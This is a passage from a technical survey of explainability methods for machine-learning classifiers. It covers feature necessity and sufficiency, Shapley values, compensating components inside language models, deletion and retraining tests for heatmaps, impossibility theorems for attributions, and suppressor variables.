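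Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) search for what they call pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) summarises these as features whose presence or absence is decisive for the label. In an image of a "3", the strokes that are enough for the classifier to recognise the digit would be a pertinent positive. The gap on the left would be a pertinent negative, because ink there could turn the "3" into a "9". Pertinent positives resemble sufficient reasons, and pertinent negatives resemble contrastive explanations. But a pertinent negative covers only additions to the image, whereas a contrastive explanation can also involve erasing a stroke.

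### Are the top-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

In practice, people often look at the top few features in a ranking and assume that changing them would alter the decision, or that they were enough to produce it. Mothilal and Tan tested both assumptions. They took rankings from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near the input and uses the weights as importance scores. Their two measures rely on searching for counterfactuals:

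- A feature's necessity is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search finds when it may change only that feature.
- A feature's sufficiency is the share it finds when it may change everything, minus the share it finds when that feature has to stay the same.

They used 200 test inputs from each of three data sets and asked for between one and eight counterfactuals per input. Adult-Income and LendingClub have eight features each, and German-Credit has 20. In German-Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. The necessity of the remaining features, which could all change together, was almost 100%. Even changing all of the top three together didn't always change the class. Sufficiency was close to zero in both Adult-Income and German-Credit, so holding a top feature fixed hardly made it harder to find counterfactuals.

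LendingClub was a partial exception, since it includes a loan grade that the company itself assigns. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature almost always produced a counterfactual when the researchers asked for only one, but necessity fell when they asked for more. Part of this drop must come from the measure, because the grade has seven levels and changing it alone can give at most six different counterfactuals. Necessity therefore cannot exceed 75% when eight are requested. With DiCE as the search method, the top feature's sufficiency was still below 20%.

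These numbers are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they look. By the duality, a single feature is sufficient only if it belongs to every contrastive explanation, and a model with 20 features and many ways to alter the class may have no such feature. The German-Credit comparison is also uneven, because it compares one feature with 17. Higher-ranked features did generally have higher necessity. Still, the results show that a high rank does not reliably mean either that changing the feature will change the decision or that the feature alone was enough to determine it.

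Mothilal and Tan also ranked features by how often counterfactuals changed them. In German-Credit, the two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th came top in the DiCE ranking for 98% of the inputs. DiCE is designed to vary which features it changes, so one would expect it to favour features that other methods neglect. The rankings based on Wachter and colleagues' method, which isn't designed to do this, agreed better with LIME and SHAP. On hospital data with over 200 features, an analyst would have drawn a different conclusion from each tool about what decides whether a patient is admitted, because DiCE put triage features first, LIME the patient's main complaint and SHAP demographic features.

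### Necessity as a probability

Watson and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing definitions with two probabilities:

probability of sufficiency = P(the model gives the class, if the condition holds)

probability of necessity = P(the condition holds, if the model gives the class)

Both depend on which inputs one considers and how likely each is. For the two small rules, let all four combinations of A and B be equally likely, and let the condition be that A is 1.

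| Measure for feature A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sufficiency | ½ | 1 |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | ⅔ |
| Does changing A alone alter the class at (1, 1)? | Yes | No |

Under "A or B", A has a probability of necessity of ⅔, calculated over all inputs in the positive class. These include (1, 0), where changing A would change the class, and (1, 1), where it would not. Mothilal and Tan's measure is calculated for one input at a time and would give A a necessity of zero at (1, 1). A reader who sees a "necessity score" therefore has to find out which measure it is.

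The framework also relates Shapley values and counterfactual explanations to sufficiency. When the output is a class, v(S) is the probability of that class when the features in S keep their values and the others are drawn from the data. This is a probability of sufficiency. A feature's Shapley value is then the average amount by which adding it to a set raises the set's sufficiency. Counterfactual explanations are the smallest changes that are sufficient for a different class.

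Watson and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, LENS, which lists the minimal conditions whose sufficiency reaches a chosen level. In a test on 100 German-Credit inputs, LENS always reached the required level of 0.9, while Anchors, an earlier method that returns a single condition, fell short on 14%. LENS also found sets with higher sufficiency than SHAP's top features at every size, as expected, since LENS searches for sufficiency and SHAP doesn't.

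Two film-review examples show what happens when "sufficient" is not used in its strict sense. A network wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient, and replacing any one of them made the prediction negative, which is the pattern of "A and B". For the negative sentence "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", LENS reported that "choose" and "even" were each sufficient alone, but also that replacing "choose" alone would alter the class. Under the strict definition this is impossible, because "even" would still guarantee the negative class. It can happen here because the sufficiency test starts from placeholder words and puts the chosen word back, so it doesn't check whether the class stays the same for every combination of the other words.

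*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends the idea to numerical scores. A set of features is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the average score close to the actual one, and necessary if averaging it out brings the score close to the overall average. The second requirement is much stronger than altering the class, because the remaining features must carry almost no information. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature, much as a hitting set shares an element with every set it hits. It also proposes searching for a set that is both, with an adjustable balance between the two aims, because a small sufficient set can leave out other features that matter. If A and B are both 1 under "A or B", {A} is sufficient, but B keeps the output at 1 when A is averaged out.

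### A different use of "sufficient reason"

In most of the literature, a sufficient reason guarantees the class the input already has. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, instead use the term for feature values that the input lacks and that would lead to another class if it had them. Readers comparing the two uses need to check which class the reason is sufficient for.

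Their example is a classifier that suggests an outing for a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a hot day it always suggests the beach. They call "hot" a necessary reason for the beach, since any other temperature would lead to a different suggestion. "Mild" is one of their sufficient reasons against the beach.

The paper sets out nine desirable properties and proves that certain combinations are impossible. No method can do all of the following:

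- give an explanation for every input,
- use only values that the input actually has,
- guarantee that any replacement of those values alters the class.

An example shows why. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier suggests the cinema. It would suggest the beach if the day were hot, but still the cinema if it were mild. It would suggest the mountain if the friend liked skiing, but still the cinema if the friend liked climbing. Changing both features doesn't always alter the class either, because the classifier also suggests the cinema for a mild day with a friend who likes skiing. So nothing about this input is a necessary reason in their sense, although changing either feature can alter the class, which makes each a contrastive explanation. The difference between some change altering the class and every change altering it disappears when features have only two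 values, as in the "and" and "or" rules.

Compatible combinations of the nine properties lead to five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type, in which the new values change the class of this input but might not change the class of another. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons would suit people better, because one short statement covers every possible replacement, but their own example shows that a necessary reason may not exist.

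### When other parts of a network compensate

The "A or B" pattern also occurs inside language models, where the "features" are the model's own components. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final step turns the total into a score for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component adds directly to a word's score. They can also remove the component and measure how far the score falls.

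Removing a component can do less damage than its direct contribution suggests, even though later layers also lose whatever they took from it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain person plays, and removed a layer by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the effect of removal was smaller than the direct contribution, and the two measures had little correlation except in the late layers.

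The researchers examined some examples layer by layer. When they removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the correct word, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later layers of another kind, which normally lowered the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the removal, and the researchers called these first examples largely anecdotal.

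Wang and colleagues (2022) had already reported such backups in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coat to", where the right answer is "Anna". Certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another, raise the score of the right name. When these are removed, other heads raise it instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head normally contributes only +0.07 to the difference between the two names' scores, but +0.21 once the main heads are removed. The contribution of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero.

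Someone who removed only the main heads would underestimate how much they normally contribute, and removing only the backup might lead them to conclude that it does nothing. As with "A or B", the redundancy is visible only when both are missing.

Removing a component can also have a small effect when no backup takes over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are often counterweights, which always subtract from the main component's contribution and subtract less when it is removed. In an invented example, a main component contributes 4 and is weakened to 2 and then to 0. A backup would add whatever is needed to bring the total up to 3, while a counterweight would always subtract half of what the main component adds.

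| Main component | Backup | Total with backup | Counterweight | Total with counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the main component lowers the total by 1 with the backup and by 2 with the counterweight, both less than the component's direct contribution of 4. The counterweight responds linearly, while the backup does nothing until the main component drops below 3. Removing the component completely adds only one measurement, which is not enough to tell these two kinds of response apart, so Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal in steps.

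The experiment used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later parts that these neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably and linearly to the strength of the signal; 52 of them counteracted the main signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted those at two strengths in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the main signal.

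The rise from +0.07 to +0.21 in GPT-2 small fits either account, because two points always lie on a line. Ahmad and colleagues also chose which parts to study by the words they promote or suppress, and their lines hold only for signals of ordinary strength. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of more than one mechanism in Pythia-410M, a smaller model. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, the backup response grew and suppression by other heads almost disappeared. When the intervention instead cut only the direct connection from the removed heads to selected later ones, suppression still weakened, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to something that reaches them less directly.

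## Can an experiment show which question a method answers?

Researchers test heatmaps by removing parts of the input and recording how far the class score falls. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so claims that one method explains decisions better than another often rest on these tests. Samek and colleagues ran an early one in 2015 to support their view that LRP explains a classification and slopes do not.

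### Replacing the highest-ranked regions

They compared three kinds of heatmap, made with LRP, with the sizes of the slopes, and with deconvolution, an earlier method that sends a signal backwards through the network and drops its negative parts along the way. For each image and heatmap, they ranked squares of 9 × 9 pixels, filled the highest-ranked square with random colours, recorded the class score, and went on to the next square. After 100 steps, noise covered 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. Their measure is the average fall in the score:

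AOPC = average over images of [1/(L + 1)] × sum over k = 0, …, L of (original score − score after k steps)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the score falls from 10 to 6 and then to 4 in two steps, the AOPC is the average drop from the starting score, (0 + 4 + 6)/3, or about 3.3. A heatmap does well if it ranks highest the squares whose removal lowers the score most.

The test used 5,040 images from each of three data sets: ILSVRC2012, which shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. The Caffe reference model classified the objects, and a network trained on MIT Places classified the scenes. Both were standard convolutional networks of the early 2010s and much less accurate than current classifiers, so the results may not apply to current ones.

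LRP lowered the score most on all three data sets, and deconvolution came second. The slopes did worse than a random order of squares on SUN397, but the same network's slopes did clearly better than random on MIT Places, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The network was not trained on SUN397 images, so its score may vary erratically around them, and slopes describe this local variation. The explanation is plausible, but the two data sets also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not separate those differences from the effect of training.

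### A test that is itself a change

Filling a square with noise changes the image, so the test measures how far the score moves after a large change. This is one of the three change questions, and the method that does best on it may not be the one that best shows what speaks for the class.

Samek and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that the test might favour LRP because LRP's contributions add up to the score, a property called conservation. They reply that the test uses only the order of the squares and does not depend on conservation. They also think the setup slightly disadvantaged LRP, which assumes that a score of zero means maximal uncertainty, whereas these networks had learned only to give the right class the highest score. This answers the objection about conservation but leaves open whether the test favours the kind of question LRP addresses.

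The loan model suggests that an experiment can show which question a method answers. The approved applicant has four features to remove, and each removed feature needs a replacement value. This could be zero or a random value from the ranges used earlier, which average 5 for income, 2.5 for debt, 20 for years in the job and 6 for missed payments.

| Feature | Fall in score when replaced with zero | Average fall when replaced at random |
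|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | −1 |
| Debt | −3 | 4.5 |
| Years in job | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 24 |

Removing features in order of their contributions, measured from zero, would take out income first, then years in the job, missed payments and debt. Removing them in order of sensitivity would take out missed payments first, then debt, income and years in the job. If zeros replace the removed values, the AOPC is 4.1 for the contributions and 0.3 for the sensitivities. If random values replace them, it is 5.2 and 20, respectively, so the ranking of the two methods reverses.

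The average fall for a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the average replacement. This is the feature's contribution, with the average replacement as the reference input. For a weighted sum, the best possible order is therefore always the order of the contributions measured from the average replacement, whichever replacements the experimenter chooses. The sensitivities won the second test only because they happened to give the same order.

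In images, random colours average to a medium grey, so Samek and colleagues' test roughly measures which squares raise the score compared with grey noise. That is close to what contributions measure, so the test favours them over slopes. In the scooter photograph, for instance, a test guided by the slopes would put noise on the empty road, which would probably change the score little. A test that shifted every pixel slightly according to the sign of its slope, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, would favour the slopes.

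Samek and colleagues say much the same. They write that changing the regions a gradient highlights lowers the score only if the change is in a very particular direction, whereas they want regions where "changing them in any kind will likely destroy the prediction". This is a sensible way to define what the score depends on, but it measures the effect of a change. Treating that effect as evidence requires assuming that a region speaks for the class to the extent that destroying it lowers the score. The assumption fails when the evidence is redundant. In a photograph of two cars, each may be enough for the label "car", so covering either one may hardly affect the score.

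### Deletion and insertion

Later work usually runs the test in both directions. A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, as Samek and colleagues did. An insertion test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. In the version that Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, use, p is the probability of the class and q runs over several shares of the image:

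deletion = average over q of p(image with the highest-ranked share q replaced)

insertion = average over q of p(image with the lowest-ranked share q replaced)

A good heatmap should have a low deletion score, which roughly corresponds to necessity, and a high insertion score, which roughly corresponds to sufficiency. Under the rule "A or B", A alone would pass the insertion test but fail the deletion test, and the reverse would hold under "A and B". Neither test establishes a sufficient reason or a contrastive explanation in the strict sense, because each uses only one replacement.

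Zhang and McMillan computed both scores for many methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. These are some of their results for VGG16:

| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 |
| Sizes of slopes | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions based on a late layer of the network, is best at insertion and worst at deletion, while integrated gradients is worst at insertion and best at deletion. The sizes of the slopes came last in Samek and colleagues' test but did better than Grad-CAM at deletion here.

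A likely reason is that integrated gradients and slopes pick out scattered pixels. Blackening scattered pixels in a photograph quickly disrupts a network's classification, and keeping only scattered pixels on a black background leaves little to recognise. Part of each score would then reflect how unusual the damaged image is for the network rather than which pixels mattered in the original.

### Retraining on damaged images

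Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

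Their remedy is called remove and retrain, or ROAR. For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should drop quickly as more pixels are replaced. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each condition. On artificial data with known informative features, a deliberately wrong ranking looked good when the model was not retrained, but ROAR showed that it was poor.

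Removing the pixels that slopes or integrated gradients ranked highest did less damage than removing random pixels, on all three collections and at every level of removal. Guided backpropagation did no better, and a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network matched or beat all three methods. The same methods had seemed to work when they were tested without retraining.

Two variants did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared adds noise to the photograph 15 times, squares the slopes each time and averages the squares. VarGrad takes the variance of the slopes over the noisy copies. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes without squaring them, was worse than random. Squaring without the noisy copies made the basic methods only slightly better than random. The researchers could not fully explain the gain, but noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects,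 while the others removed pixels spread over the picture. They did not test LRP.

Retraining removes one problem but creates another, because the new networks are not the one that made the original decision. Suppose every photograph of a horse has a watermark, and a network relies only on the watermark. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is correct. But if the watermark is removed from all the photographs, a new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, and its accuracy may not fall at all. By this test, the correct heatmap looks useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features, and they remove pixels at several levels, hoping that accuracy will drop once all the redundant ones are gone. Strictly, ROAR tests which pixels carry information that a network could use, rather than which pixels the original network used.

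The test may also favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and another method that produces smooth maps did best. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred their own method's heatmaps, its result improved to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. When pixels are removed according to a blurred map, they go in connected patches, so neighbouring pixels can't fill in for each other. This might explain some of the success of the variants that removed whole objects.

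Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite test, in which the new networks receive only the highest-ranked pixels. Nearly all the methods got similar scores, so the test hardly distinguished them.

### High scores from a different computation

A heatmap can also score well when the pixels it ranks highly lead the network to the right class by a different internal route. Zhang and McMillan showed this by searching directly for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. Their search found rankings that scored 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, while the best existing methods they compared reached 0.487 and 0.566. The resulting heatmaps were fragmented patches, and their deletion scores on ImageNet were worse than those of any other method.

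To find out whether these heatmaps relied on the original computation, the researchers switched off channels in a late layer, where each channel responds to one kind of pattern. Using the intact photograph, they switched channels off one by one, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off. The existing methods shown for comparison kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion score, while the optimised heatmaps kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered the score for any method, so the losses were not simply due to having fewer channels.

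The search worked even when it started from an all-black image instead of a photograph, and got the networks to give a requested class in at least 92.8% of attempts. No pixel of a black image is evidence for a class such as zebra, so the pattern of replaced pixels must have produced the prediction.

Zhang and McMillan's correction, ClipGrad, keeps the search from moving the network's internal activity further from its values on the intact photograph. Its strictest version reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1% or less and the surviving share of the score to 36% and 42%, similar to those of existing methods. Its insertion scores on ImageNet were still slightly higher than theirs.

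Their test of internal agreement also has limits. Switching channels off can put the network into an unnatural state, just as blackening pixels can, and they do not say how low the surviving share must be for a heatmap to count as faithful. In a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels, the share was 45% for the optimised heatmaps and 47% for a version of LRP designed for transformers. This share could not distinguish the deliberately misleading heatmaps from those of an established method, although the black images and the internal activity still could.

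### What contributions cannot reveal about changes

The tests so far have checked whether a heatmap predicts the effect of large replacements. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask whether a user can infer from a feature's contribution how the score responds when that feature changes near its actual value. They prove that, for a large family of methods, the user is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

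The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Its methods satisfy completeness, which here means that the contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score over the reference inputs. They also satisfy a version of linearity, under which a feature's contribution depends only on its own function if the model is a sum of single-feature functions.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take every value in some interval around its actual value, and that some reference inputs lie outside that interval. It also assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks with a moderate number of units meet this second requirement.

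A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be x = 2 and the reference 0, and suppose the score at 2 is 0. By completeness, the contribution of x is the score at 2 minus the score at 0.

| Score near x = 2 | Score at x = 0 | Contribution of x |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with x | −1 | +1 |
| Falls as x rises | −1 | +1 |
| Rises with x | +1 | −1 |
| Rises with x | 0 | 0 |

Straight lines can connect the two regions in every row. The first two models get the same contribution, but raising x has opposite effects on their scores. The last model gets a contribution of zero although its score changes with x. Looking at a smaller interval around 2 does not help, because the score at 0 can still be anything.

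The proof extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and that number as its contribution. Whatever rule a user applies to the contributions,

guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour + guaranteed chance of recognising the other ≤ 1

A coin toss gives ½ + ½. The two behaviours can be "rises" and "falls", which matters to an applicant deciding whether to raise or lower a feature. They can also be "reacts" and "doesn't react", which matters to an auditor who suspects that a model uses a watermark on X-ray images. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem shows to be unsafe.

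"Guaranteed" refers to the worst model in the class, which training might never produce, so the researchers also looked at averages. For the curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution and a suitable reference, the contribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both which direction raised the output and which features affected it. On simple tables, slopes and LIME could do better. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, none of the methods beat guessing by much. These experiments are a better guide to practice than the theorem, but they cover only small changes to one feature at a time.

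There are still ways to learn what a change would do. If the model is a weighted sum, complete and linear methods recover its behaviour correctly. If the change is sufficiently small, the slope correctly predicts its effect. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again, as often as necessary. For example, a lender that can rerun the model with a higher income doesn't need income's contribution to tell an applicant whether earning more would help.

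The theorem does not show that contributions are wrong. In the first two rows of the table, x = 2 scores 1 more than x = 0, which is all that the contribution measures. The theorem also does not cover LRP's positive-only rule, but that is no reason to trust the rule more.

Other researchers have since proved related limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that contributions of single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes assigning contributions to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

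### Splitting a response into three parts

Deletion tests usually record only the size of a response. Lei You's preprint *DECAF* (August 2026) proposes a way to keep more of the information. The name stands for "decomposition of evidence, contradiction, and fragility".

The method compares two versions of an input that differ in one respect, such as a dog on grass and the same dog on a road. Both start as the same blurred image and gradually become sharp. At each stage, the software records the difference between the two "dog" probabilities. Then it sorts these differences by how they relate to the final one:

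- If the final difference is large enough, earlier differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction.
- If the final difference is below a threshold, all the earlier differences count as fragility.

Suppose the differences at four stages are 0, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. Their average size is 0.15, of which 0.125 is evidence and 0.025 is contradiction. If the last difference were 0.01 instead, the whole average would count as fragility. Evidence, contradiction and fragility always add up to the average size of the response.

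In DECAF, "evidence" means that the model's reaction to a swapped background is in the same direction as its final reaction. DECAF does not divide a score among the features, so it gives a more detailed answer to the question of what would change the decision, rather than a new answer to the question of what speaks for "dog".

In one controlled experiment, 30 networks learned tasks in which a new wall colour preserved, removed or reversed the effect of an object's colour. Contradiction correlated strongly with how often the predicted labels swapped (0.961). The size of the response had almost no correlation with the frequency of these swaps (−0.036).

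The main audit used 72 image classifiers, 24 ready-made and 48 trained for the purpose, and photographs from ImageNet-9, which puts the same object on different backgrounds. A detailed comparison covered 32 of the classifiers and used three kinds of behaviour, defined without using DECAF's three parts. In the first, a new background changes the prediction or lowers the true class's probability by at least 0.20. In the second, the prediction switches to the class that belongs to the new background. In the third, the new background makes almost no difference, but other damage to the background, such as noise or blur, does. In 8,289 comparisons between cases matched for nearly equal response size, DECAF's largest part agreed with an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for size alone.

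This gap overstates DECAF's advantage. A single number gives no basis for choosing among three behaviours, so 35.0% is about what guessing would achieve. The third behaviour also requires a final difference below 0.02, the same threshold at which DECAF starts to count a response as fragility, so some of the agreement follows from the definitions. A stricter comparison tests how well each measure separates cases that show a behaviour from cases that don't, among responses of similar size. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DECAF scored 0.677 and size alone scored 0.517. For the first behaviour, the final difference alone scored 0.960, higher than the 0.930 for DECAF's evidence.

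The results also depend on how the images become sharp. When they sharpened patch by patch instead of all at once, the total response grew by about 80%. Evidence barely changed, but fragility more than quadrupled. You states that the three parts depend on the chosen pair of inputs, the route and the threshold, and do not explain why a model reacts as it does.

DECAF has also been used to rank image parts, and the results show how much a method benefits when the test changes images the same way the method does. FunnyBirds is a collection of artificial birds with removable parts such as wings and beaks. One simple method ranks the parts by how far the score moves when each is removed. When the test also removed parts, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.913 with the measured effects, higher than DECAF's. When the test instead painted over the parts or covered them with background texture,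 the simple ranking's correlation was 0.324 and DECAF's was 0.406. On ordinary photographs, a sampling method for Shapley values had the highest correlation in a test that used the same patch deletions as the method, but on FunnyBirds, when parts were replaced with paint or background texture, it had a lower correlation than even the simple ranking.

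## Does what counts for the class in the model indicate it in the world?

Deletion tests and retraining check an explanation against the behaviour of models, but readers often take the explanation to describe the world as well. If a heatmap marks a brain region as important for predicting a disease, doctors will probably conclude that the region has something to do with the disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that this conclusion can be wrong even if the model predicts very well. The important feature may be a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the true class but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

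### Age and blood pressure

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can diagnose the disease better if it corrects for age, which is then a suppressor variable.

The arithmetic comes from a two-feature example that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) introduced in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Let the class be +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, with both equally common, and let

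x₁ = class + noise₁

x₂ = noise₂

Here x₁ stands for blood pressure and x₂ for age, each measured from its average in a suitable unit. The two noise terms have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Age by itself gives no information about the class, so a diagnosis from age alone would be right half the time.

But age does say something about the noise in the blood pressure. The best estimate of noise₁ from x₂ is x₂ times the covariance of the two noises divided by the variance of x₂. The covariance is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.506, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.01. Subtracting this estimate from the blood pressure leaves

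x₁ − 1.01x₂ = class + remaining noise

The variance of the remaining noise is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, down from 0.8. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any diagnosis, so Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, scale them until their squares add up to 1. This means dividing by √(1 + 1.01²), or about 1.42:

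f = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂

The model misdiagnoses about 3% of patients, compared with 13% for a model that uses only blood pressure, and no other model makes fewer mistakes on these data. Yet the feature that looks useless has a slightly larger weight than the informative one. If the correlation is −0.8 and the variances are 1 and 0.15, its weight is more than twice as large.

A patient with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1 is older than average and has high blood pressure. Her score is 0.34, so the model classifies her as ill.

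| What the method computes for this patient | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LRP's basic rule, integrated gradients from the average patient, marginal Shapley values | +1.05 | −0.71 |
| Conditional Shapley values | +0.58 | −0.23 |
| Shortest change that brings the score to 0 | −0.24 | +0.24 |

LIME's weights are roughly proportional to the gradient here because the model is a weighted sum. Every method in the table gives age a nonzero number, and all of these numbers are correct about the model. A younger patient with the same blood pressure would get a higher score. But a doctor who concluded from the −0.71 that old age is evidence against the disease would be wrong, because the disease is equally common at every age.

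The row of conditional Shapley values is the most surprising, because these values do take the correlation between the features into account. Knowing only a patient's age leaves the expected score at zero, so age contributes nothing when it is added first. When it is added second, it corrects the blood pressure and changes the expected score. Age's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, −0.23.

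Deletion tests don't catch the problem either. Removing age from the model raises its error rate from 3% to 13%, so a heatmap that highlights age will look accurate. Retraining makes no difference, because a new model without age can't do better than 13%.

### Changing an entry and changing the world

In the second example from 2014, feature 1 equals the target minus feature 2, and feature 2 is unrelated to the target. The best model adds the two features, which recovers the target exactly, with no leftover noise.

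An invented payroll shows what this means. A classifier has to say whether an employee's gross salary is at least 3,000, but it sees only her take-home pay and her deductions. The deductions are payments into a savings plan, and employees choose them without regard to their salary. The model's score is

f = take-home pay + deductions − 3,000

An employee with a salary of 3,200 and deductions of 500 takes home 2,700. Her score is 200, so the model correctly classifies her salary as high. Suppose the average employee has a salary of 3,000 and deductions of 300, and also takes home 2,700. Measured from this average, her take-home pay contributes 0 to the score and her deductions contribute the full +200, even though deductions carry no information about salaries.

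If a clerk lowers the entry for deductions from 500 to 200 and changes nothing else on the form, the score falls from 200 to −100 and the class changes. But if the employee really pays 300 less into the plan, her take-home pay rises by 300, so the score stays at 200 and her true salary still exceeds 3,000 by 200.

| Question | Answer about the model | Answer about the world |
|---|---|---|
| What speaks for a high salary? | The deductions, which contribute +200 | Take-home pay; the deductions alone say nothing |
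| What would alter the class? | Lowering the entry for deductions by more than 200 | Only a different salary |

Both questions about a classifier's decision can be asked about the model or about the world, and for either question a suppressor can make the two answers differ. Gradients and counterfactual explanations describe a change to one input feature while the others stay fixed. They are reliable guides to a real change only if the other features would in fact stay fixed.

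Even a real change that moves the score may not change what the score is meant to predict. In the blood pressure example, a drug that lowered the pressure would lower the score, but the patient would still have the disease. Haufe and colleagues make the same point with a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour changes the model's input but not the genes. They call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the real-world target.

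To predict what a real change would do, one has to know which features cause which. According to Haufe and colleagues, Karimi and colleagues proved that recommending changes in this way generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations, and that observational data alone cannot provide it. Karimi and colleagues also developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

### The statistical association property

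The two papers led by Wilming and the 2026 paper propose a minimum requirement for methods whose results people will read as statements about the world. In the 2026 paper it has the name "statistical association property":

if a method gives feature j an importance other than zero, then feature j and the true class are statistically dependent

The implication holds in only one direction. A method may give zero to a feature that is associated with the class, for instance because the model ignores it. The property is necessary for a good explanation of this kind but far from sufficient, since a method that gave zero to every feature would also satisfy it.

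Gradients, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both common versions of Shapley values lack this property. So do pixel deletion and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model predicts. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for most of these methods on the two-feature example. One counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks the property, but it doesn't show how often the method goes wrong on real data.

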